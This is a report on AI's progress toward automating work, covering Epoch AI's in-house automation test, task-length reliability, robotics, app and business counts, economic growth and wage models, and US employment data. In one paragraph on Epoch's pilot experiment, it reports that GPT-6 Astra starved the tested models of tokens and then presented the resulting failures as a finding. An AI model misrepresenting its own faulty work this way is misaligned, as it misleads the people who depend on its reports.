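Epoch AI has tried to automate its own jobs. In November 2026, its researcher Kelly Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from the institute. None of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*).

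Hong had run the test on earlier models in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

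Epoch scored the models' work against the checklists it would use for a person's. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

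The models did best at coding and data analysis. In one pilot experiment, however, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow when designing a graphic in Epoch's style, but its chart was cluttered, while a human designer's was simple.

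According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these results if an employee had submitted them. That is a demanding standard for a single attempt, since human employees also get drafts back with comments. Even a draft that fails it can save time. If a report takes a researcher ten hours to write, and checking and correcting an AI draft takes four, the draft saves six hours. But to correct the draft, the researcher needs to know what a good report looks like, and a beginner may not.

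Epoch removed one task from the test because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In February, Anson Ho, another Epoch researcher, had tried to automate his work. The AI failed every task, but Ho predicted this would change by the end of the decade.

This was a small test at one research institute, which also set the standard. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, drawing on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It reports mainly gradual improvement across many tasks and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. Gradual improvement can still have sudden effects. For example, an employer may check every result while a model gets 90% of them right, and stop checking once it gets 99.5% right.

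### Why long tasks fail

Carrying out an idea takes many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is:

chance of success = p^n

At 99% per step, 100 steps give 0.99^100, or about 37%. The table shows how much small differences in reliability matter.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
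|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent can also notice and correct its mistakes. If it catches nine in ten of them, 99% reliability per step effectively becomes 99.9%, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Programming suits this well because an agent can run the code and see whether it works. In Epoch's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra misread the sign that something had gone wrong, so its mistake ended up in the conclusions.

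METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate on the curve is 50%. Modest improvements per step can make the time horizon grow rapidly, because cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

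In early 2025, the leading model's horizon was about an hour. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was over ten hours. The interval around that estimate was wide, from several hours to several days, because the test contained few tasks that long. Models have improved since then.

A 50% chance of success is too low for many purposes. Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that if the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, an agent reaches 80% reliability only on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% on tasks about one-seventieth as long. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, that means tasks of about four hours at 80% and ten minutes at 99%. In METR's first results, the 80% horizon was shorter than this, at about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

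Time horizons also don't carry over well to other kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety found that current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but can't do some things that take a skilled person little time, such as transcribing music or play-testing a real-time game. A project can therefore fail because of one short step.

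Video games also test how well models make long sequences of decisions. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, which punishes small mistakes more, the best model won 20% of games, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

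### What robots can do

An agent on a computer can't bake bread or fit a pipe, but robots already do a lot of physical work where people have arranged the surroundings for them. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use. Most repeat a few movements on a production line. Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in the parts of several American cities that their operators have mapped and tested.

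Robots that can take on an unfamiliar job in an ordinary home or workshop are much less developed, although they improved quickly in the autumn of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the programs that control robots. In November 2026 the best program succeeded at least four times out of five on 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks, up from 25% three months earlier. The share had risen by only eight percentage points in the year before that. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of any system designed specifically to control robots.

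Playground also reports that the leader's odds of beating π0, an older robot-control model, rose more than ninefold in those three months, to 104 to 1. The leader's share of wins rose from about 92% to 99%, so the ninefold figure doesn't mean that robots can do nine times as much. Robots are still slow, and most of the tasks set for real robots remain unsolved.

If the autumn's pace continued for a year, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, within minutes and for about $12 each. Three months is a short period to project from, and Playground sells robot evaluations. Even $12 would be expensive for many jobs, since a worker who earns $20 an hour and needs three minutes for the same task costs $1.

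There are also few general-purpose robots. The market research company Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. Many went to laboratories, exhibitions and trial sites, so shipments are weak evidence of useful work. Altman's scenario, in which robots build more robots, starts with a million humanoids, which is less than one for every thousand people. If yearly shipments doubled from the 2025 level, the total would reach about 820,000 by the end of 2030, and if they tripled, it would pass a million in 2029.

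### Digital and physical research

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, predicted that digital research would advance more than physical research by 2030. A mathematician can check an idea on a computer, while a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. Evidence from late 2026 supports this prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Linford (2026), in *Belgium halts Google's data center as permits reshape AI*, reports that a Google system wrote a proof about factoring after a single prompt from a person. *AI in 2030* had predicted more modest help in mathematics, such as turning a sketch of a proof into a formal one.

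Biology shows how the two kinds of research fit together. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* that OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design proteins and a laboratory tested 322 of them. Thirty-five, about 11%, attached to their targets. At that rate, testing 20 designs would give about a 90% chance of finding at least one that attaches, though the rate probably varies between targets. Better designs therefore reduce the number of experiments needed but don't replace them. A protein that attaches to its target may still fail as a medicine, and tests in people usually take years.

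### More apps, firms and papers

If AI already helps many people carry out their ideas, public records should show more finished projects. Several counts have risen, but other factors could also explain most of the increases, and making something is easier than getting people to use it.

**Apps.** Appfigures, a company that tracks app stores, counted about 60% more new apps in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. AI coding tools are a likely cause, since they let untrained people build apps and professionals build more of them. Some of the rise may come from copies of popular apps, or from developers adding AI features that users want. Appfigures estimated that total downloads fell by about 3% in 2025. Spending in apps rose by about a fifth, so users have not lost interest, but these figures are no evidence that they are trying many more apps.

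**Software projects.** The 45% rise in new projects on GitHub is hard to interpret, because anyone can create a project and many never have a second user. More contributions can also burden the volunteers who maintain popular software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports in January 2026 after receiving large numbers of AI-written ones. Only about one in 20 reports in 2025 had described a real vulnerability. But around the same time, researchers with better AI tools found dozens of real faults in curl.

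In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. After researchers seemed to start using AI for writing, their output rose by about a third on a large site for physics, mathematics and computing, and by more than half on sites for biology and social science. The gains were largest for researchers who probably don't speak English as a first language, which suggests that AI helped them overcome a language barrier. But the team inferred AI use from writing style, and researchers may start using AI just when they have more to publish. Polished writing also became a worse sign of quality. Among papers written with AI, those with more complex language were less likely to be published in a journal. AI also plays a growing role in mathematics publications, according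 to Stewart.

**New businesses.** Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and 5.5 million in 2023, according to the US Census Bureau. Applications had already reached 5.4 million in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's launch, so the pandemic, remote work and online selling explain the rise better than AI does. An application is only a request for a tax number, and most applicants never hire anyone.

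**Very small firms.** *AI-Native Firms* (2026), by Kim and Koning, who also ran the trial with 515 start-ups, is a study of start-ups built around AI. According to *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), these firms are smaller than comparable ones, with fewer layers of management and a larger share of engineers. AI may be doing work that would otherwise need more staff. Engineers who prefer small teams may also be more likely to start such companies, or the firms may sell products that need little sales or support work.

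Individual success stories can't settle whether AI is changing what a few people can do, because software companies have been able to reach millions of people with tiny teams for years. Base44, which let people build apps by describing them, was six months old and had eight employees when the website company Wix bought it for $80 million in 2025. But Instagram had only 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, long before generative AI. A small bakery or building firm with unusually high sales per worker would be better evidence.

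Records from inside established companies have a similar weakness. Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, found that the amount of text produced for ChatGPT's enterprise customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold among firms that were already customers by June 2025, so new customers account for only part of the increase. But this total measures the amount of text rather than its usefulness, so a long report that nobody reads adds more to it than a short answer that prevents a mistake.

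### From a working design to a product people buy

By late 2026 an agent can help someone who has an idea for a better bicycle lamp with the research, draw a 3D model, write the lamp's software and build a website, steps that used to take several specialists. The results on 3D projects suggest that the 3D model will often need correction. The tests don't measure most of the remaining work.

The inventor has to decide whether the lamp is worth making. An agent can list competitors and estimate costs, but it may not know that local cyclists dislike charging another device. Kenyan business owners who got similar advice did better or worse depending partly on which suggestions they chose. In Epoch's tests, AI did worst on tasks that required judgement. This may change as models improve and learn more about particular users.

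Then she needs money and physical work. A mould for the plastic case can cost thousands of dollars, far more than using AI to design it, and somebody has to assemble and test the lamps. A factory may already use robots, but it will charge for setting them up and may refuse a small order. AI could reduce the number of failed prototypes, as it can with proteins, but each prototype still takes materials and time.

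Permit requirements can delay even the richest companies. In November 2026 Belgian authorities stopped Google from finishing a nearly complete data centre in Farciennes because the company no longer had a valid permit, Linford reports. A lamp needs only routine safety approval, but a clinic or a house needs much more. AI can fill in the forms, but if everyone uses it to apply, queues may grow unless officials also use it to process applications.

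Customers also have to trust the lamp. Good photographs and fluent descriptions used to suggest that a seller had put some effort into a product. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Americans now identify images from recent AI models only 54% of the time, close to guessing, compared with 71% for early models from the image company Midjourney. Buyers may rely more on known brands, independent reviews and guarantees. All of these favour established sellers, because a newcomer needs time to build a record of reliable products.

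Customers' attention is the hardest of these to expand. Robots could make physical work cheaper, and governments could speed up permits, but people won't have more hours in the day. If AI doubles the number of new lamps, games or novels and people try the same number as before, each one gets half as many customers on average. Better search tools could help buyers find products that suit them, and some people will be happy to make things only for themselves or their friends. But cheaper production also means more competitors for anyone who wants to earn a living from an idea.

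## Economic models: what abundant intelligence would do to output and wages

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". How much abundant intelligence would raise output depends on the economy's other inputs, just as an inventor with a finished design still needs a mould, a factory and customers. Economists' estimates range from a productivity gain of less than 1% in ten years to growth so fast that income becomes infinite before 2060.

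In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute the range of forecasts largely to different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. AI researchers tend to expect AI that can do almost everything people can, while most economists don't. The models also differ in how much the tasks AI can't do limit output, which matters just as much.

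### A small economy with two kinds of work

Economists who study automation usually divide production into tasks. Running a café involves cognitive tasks, such as planning the menu and doing the accounts, and physical tasks, such as cooking and cleaning. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of zero, buyers need the two inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

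Suppose an economy uses cognitive work C and physical work P, and the elasticity is 0.5. Its output is:

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

If C and P both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much cognitive work raises output to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. As cognitive work grows without limit, the 0.05 shrinks toward zero and output approaches 2. Output can't rise beyond that unless P also rises, just as a café with perfect plans and accounts can't serve more meals than its cooks can make.

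The table shows how the result changes if the two kinds of work replace each other more easily, or if robots also increase physical work.

| Assumption | Output with 10 times the cognitive work | Output with unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Elasticity 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | No limit |
| Elasticity 0.5, robots double physical work | 3.3 | 4 |
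| Elasticity 0.5, robots raise physical work tenfold | 10 | 20 |

Altman's claim is therefore true in this economy if cognitive work can easily replace physical work, or if AI leads to enough robots. Abundant energy helps too, but only as far as there are machines, materials and people to use it. Even with unlimited robots, land could still limit output. If land had a weight of 0.1 in the formula and the other two inputs 0.45 each, unlimited amounts of both would raise output only tenfold.

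### A small gain over ten years

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

This is the total gain over ten years in *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. GDP could rise somewhat more, because AI also leads companies to invest. The cost saving comes from studies of early AI tools, including Noy and Zhang's trial with writers and the study of customer support agents. On average the tools saved 27% of labour costs, or 14.4% of total costs.

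The result depends almost entirely on those two percentages. If AI affected 20% of tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give 10%. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points, compared with less than 0.1 in Acemoglu's estimate.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu's calculation leaves out AI's effect on research, which could be its most important contribution. Even a modest change, such as more fields relying on heavy computing to make discoveries, could double productivity growth, according to the post. This omission matters less for 2030 than for later decades, because a new medicine or material usually takes years to reach customers. The age of Acemoglu's evidence is a bigger problem. His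 figure is a reasonable estimate of what the chatbots of 2023 would do as they spread, but agents can now often do a day's programming.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford University start from the opposite extreme and ask what would happen if AI did some tasks in unlimited amounts. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the remaining tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. If the tasks that AI takes over now account for a share *s* of GDP, and the elasticity between tasks is σ, then:

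new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When *s* and σ are both 0.5, the formula gives 2, as in the small economy above. The table applies it to software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and to two estimates of how much of the economy is cognitive work.

| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain if cognitive work is a third of GDP | Gain if it is half |
|---|---|---|---|
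| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and assume that cognitive work accounts for half of all pay, or a third of GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar gain of 19% from a later essay by Jones, but there cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19% at an elasticity of 0.2. So the gain from replacing half the economy's inputs could be anywhere from 19% to 700%, depending on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI.

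The history of computers is some evidence that the elasticity is low. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. The share of American output that goes to information technology has also fallen, according to Jones's lecture slides. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown as computing got cheaper. But older computers did a narrow range of tasks, and AI that can do most cognitive work might replace other inputs more easily.

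#### How growth could speed up

Those calculations keep the set of automated tasks fixed, but Jones and Tonetti also model what happens as that set grows. Automating a task raises productivity growth because it moves the task from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Automation also helps people find new ideas, which lead to further automation.

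They simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 will be only 13% higher than with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth will exceed 6% a year by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Jones's slightly newer slides give 7.3% and 13% for those years. In the fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result means only that nothing in the model stops growth once machines can do everything.

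Even a few tasks left unautomated would greatly limit output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, unlimited automation of 95% of tasks would make the economy only about 3.6 times as large.

The fast case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, but American income per person grew far more slowly in the following years. The historical estimates are also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had done in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

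#### Robots and targeted research

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that change will be faster. It forecasts robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Some weak links such as energy would remain, but human labour would mostly not be one of them, so the elasticity between human and automated tasks would stop mattering.

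The disagreement is mainly about dates, because Jones and Tonetti also predict explosive growth once machines can do every task. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American military's research agency held a driverless race in 2005. The small number of humanoid robots also supports a later date. Even if general-purpose robots worked well by 2030, manufacturers would need years to build enough of them to replace much of the world's physical labour.

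Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines across all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are greatest. AI might also help people with the tasks it can't do alone. A nurse who gets good advice from AI does the job better, but in the model, each task is done either by machines or by people.

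Companies have always had a reason to automate their most expensive tasks, so the historical data already include some of this effect. But AI could let them do it much faster. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

### When automation pays for more automation

In *GATE* (2025), a model built by Epoch AI's researchers, investment responds to AI's success. The first part of the model converts spending on chips and research into *effective compute*, the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms. The second converts effective compute into automated tasks, and the third calculates how much the economy then produces. Part of the extra output pays for more chips and research, which automate more tasks.

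Whether this loop accelerates depends on how much output each round of AI spending adds and how much of that output goes back into AI. Suppose $1 trillion of spending on AI adds $3 trillion to output, and people reinvest 40% of that in AI. Spending rises to $1.2 trillion in the next round and $1.44 trillion in the one after. If the same $1 trillion adds only $2 trillion, the next round is $0.8 trillion, and spending keeps shrinking. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI. The increase shows that companies expect large returns, but it doesn't show that they will get them.

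*GATE*'s most important assumption is that more computing keeps automating more labour. The model does not separate manual from cognitive tasks, so with enough chips AI takes over a café's dishwashing in the same way as its accounts. The model will be too optimistic if automating physical work needs different breakthroughs or if robots take a long time to build. To account for this, users can make tasks harder to substitute, full automation more demanding or rapid construction more expensive. They can also add an input in fixed supply, such as land.

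Another objection is that *GATE* models investment as the choices of an imaginary planner who wants the best result for society and, in the basic version, knows the future. Real investors may panic, or invest too little because competitors would share the benefits of their research. Epoch AI offers optional settings for uncertainty and underinvestment. These make *GATE* useful for comparing assumptions, but its growth figures are no more reliable than the settings used to produce them.

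### Can millions of virtual researchers remove the limits?

AI systems that do research could in principle invent ways around scarce inputs, for example by designing better robots or cheaper power plants. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

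*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) identifies a bottleneck that most growth models leave out. Adding a second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team adds little if it makes the same discovery as the first. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

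Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days. Ninety days go to work that could be divided among many researchers, and ten go to experiments that must be run one after another. A million virtual researchers could finish the divisible work almost at once, but the project would still take ten days. Only faster experiments or a different method could shorten it further.

Better tools, such as accurate simulators and systems for coordinating teams of agents, can raise this limit. Trammell considers three cases:

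- If the tools improve at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, progress can accelerate as much as in the usual models.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, only later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

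Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem and measuring when extra agents start to repeat each other's work. He still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion in technology. AIs that do research may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and start with the same knowledge, and they may become more capable as well as more numerous.

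A commentator on the forum LessWrong argued in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the limit does not apply to growth in which robots build more robots. This is correct, because copying a useful robot requires no new ideas. But such growth requires robots that can already do most physical work, and the metals, land and energy to build and run them.

It is similarly uncertain whether AI research can accelerate without more chips or people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that AI would have to learn to do more research tasks and do each one with less computing. Without new abilities, progress would be limited by the tasks that still need people, and without efficiency gains, the same chips would have to cover more work. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations based on recent trends. Too little progress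 in efficiency is the more likely obstacle, but that progress is also harder to estimate because existing measurements differ by a factor of about ten. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so a shortage of those could prevent an acceleration even where the model predicts one.

Research could still speed up greatly before reaching a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold before a shortage of computing power stopped further gains. The example uses an elasticity of about 0.83, much higher than the one Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

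### What the models imply for 2030

Only some of these results have dates. The table shows how much extra output the dated ones imply at the end of 2030, counting the two ten-year estimates from the start of 2024.

| Estimate | Extra output by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 0.5% |
| Aghion and Bunel | About 5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Less than 4%, the gain that Coey cites for 2040 |
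| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy like the computer industry | About 40%, if the acceleration had started in 2020 |

The estimated gains from unlimited software or cognitive work leave out how long automation would take, so they are not forecasts for any year. Korinek and Suh's wage scenarios, described below, and Trammell's three cases also have no dates. *GATE* can produce a path year by year, but the user's settings determine when growth speeds up. A gain of a few percent by 2030 seems the most reasonable reading of the dated estimates, because the fast case is already behind schedule and companies take time to reorganise. Explosive growth is possible in later decades, but for it to happen by 2030, robots would have to improve and multiply far faster than they have so far.

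A small effect on GDP would not disprove the prediction that most people will be able to carry out their ideas. If someone who could never have paid a programmer makes an app for her family, GDP barely changes. Conversable Economist adds that better health could matter more to people than any effect on economic growth. Someone who gains several healthy years from an AI-designed drug gets a benefit worth far more than the drug's price.

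### When wages rise and when they fall

Automation can raise wages by making the remaining human work more valuable, or lower them by letting employers replace workers. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, such as machines and buildings. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over increasingly complex ones.

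A simplified version of Jones and Tonetti's model shows how the race works. Suppose there is one worker and M machines, each as good as the worker at any task it can do. If machines do a share *a* of the tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, output is:

Y = 1 / (a² / M + (1 − a)²)

The wage is what an additional unit of labour would add to output, which works out at Y² × (1 − a)².

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 machines | Wage with 100 machines |
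|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 19 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 31 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

At first the wage rises because the worker can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, which now limit output. With ten machines, the wage starts to fall once machines can do about 70% of tasks. So few tasks then need a person that labour is no longer scarce, while the ten machines have to cover all the others. With 100 machines, the wage rises for longer and peaks much higher. Once machines can do every task, the worker earns only what a machine would produce in their place, even though total output is 11 with ten machines and 101 with 100.

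Korinek and Suh conclude that wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall sooner if automation outpaces investment, as in the column with ten machines. In the revised version of their paper, they add that scarce inputs such as land can make the fall worse, while automated research could raise the returns to every input, including labour.

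These results depend on how many very complex tasks there are, which nobody knows. People may also prefer a human teacher, musician or carer even when a machine could do the work, and Altman expects them to prefer human doctors. Such preferences would keep people doing some tasks permanently, but they would support wages in general only if customers spent enough on human work to employ most people who want a job.

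Actual workers can't move between jobs as easily as the worker in the example, so some people's pay can fall while the average rises. Jones compares radiologists with Uber drivers. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, and they earn more, partly because they do much besides reading scans. A self-driving car, by contrast, replaces nearly all of an Uber driver's work. By 2030, AI could therefore reduce pay in jobs made up mostly of cognitive tasks it does well, even if average wages are still rising because much physical work needs people.

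### What becomes cheap and what stays expensive

In the small economy with two kinds of work, prices change much more than output. When cognitive work increases tenfold, its unit price falls by 97% and its share of all income drops from 50% to 9%. Pay for a unit of physical work rises to 3.3 times its previous level. Software, translation, routine legal documents and designs should therefore become very cheap, while plumbing, nursing and building work become expensive by comparison until robots can do that work.

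Building a house takes cognitive work, physical work and land. Suppose a house costs $300,000, with $30,000 going to design, legal work and management, $170,000 to construction and materials, and $100,000 to land. Free cognitive work would reduce the total to $270,000. If robots then halved the cost of construction and materials, the house would cost $185,000. But if people with higher incomes bid up the price of land by 50%, the house would cost $235,000, almost two-thirds of it for land.

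Energy lies in between. Robots could build more power plants, and AI could improve their design, but plants still need sites, materials and grid connections, and data centres add to demand. If energy became abundant, energy-intensive products such as aluminium would get much cheaper, but the price of a haircut would hardly change. O'Neill and colleagues warn that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. Even if each product needed fewer resources, people might consume so much more that total resource use rose. Government limits on the damage would make energy and materials scarce again.

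Human attention stays expensive for a different reason. A music teacher can't give a one-hour lesson in ten minutes, but has to earn enough not to leave for a better-paid job. So when productivity rises elsewhere, services that still take the same amount of human time become relatively more expensive, an effect economists call *Baumol's cost disease*. The effect would reverse if machines could do nearly all other work. Teachers would have few better-paid jobs to leave for, so their wages could fall, and the price of a lesson with them.

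## Official statistics and incident reports: jobs, incomes, misuse and concentration

In economic models, AI can raise or lower wages by 2030, depending on how many tasks still need people. Official statistics will eventually show which is happening, but they come out slowly and use broad categories. For example, they count a programming graduate who works in a café as employed.

### Jobs and productivity in the United States

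American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month, not because more people found work. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

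Economists disagreed about what this meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, so employers couldn't find staff. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union thought employers were hardly hiring. Hourly pay had risen 3% in a year while prices rose 3.7%. This fits Long's view better, because employers who are short of workers usually raise pay. AI could be one cause of weak hiring, but these figures don't show whether it is.

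*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway, since AI can be a more flattering explanation than weak sales. Using a model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

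The monthly count of announced job cuts attributed to AI also varies widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 in May and 1,265 in October. Meanwhile, Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Larger job losses could come later. Companies have historically delayed layoffs from automation until recessions, according to Goldman research described in Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). If they do so again, employment figures collected while the economy is growing will understate AI's effect.

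Unemployment figures also leave out people who lose only part of their work, such as a contractor who loses a third of her projects because clients use AI instead. In a survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five American workers said AI now does tasks they once gave to a colleague or contractor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online labour platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

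US output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026). It should be growing unusually fast if AI were already doing much of the country's work. The figure may be somewhat too low. Epoch AI estimates that official statistics understate American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they omit most of the income that Nvidia generates in the country. But correcting for this would reflect gains from selling AI chips rather than from using AI.

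More activity also doesn't always lead to a proportional increase in products. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* cites a finding that coding agents increased the lines of code written by up to 741% but the number of released products by only 20%.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by *exposure*, an estimate of how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Comparing the two gives:

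0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still rose by about 4%.

Employers hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI but did not dismiss more of them. The decline was greatest in occupations where people mostly have Claude complete tasks for them, and there was no such pattern where people mostly work on tasks together with Claude. This is what we would expect if AI were replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline.

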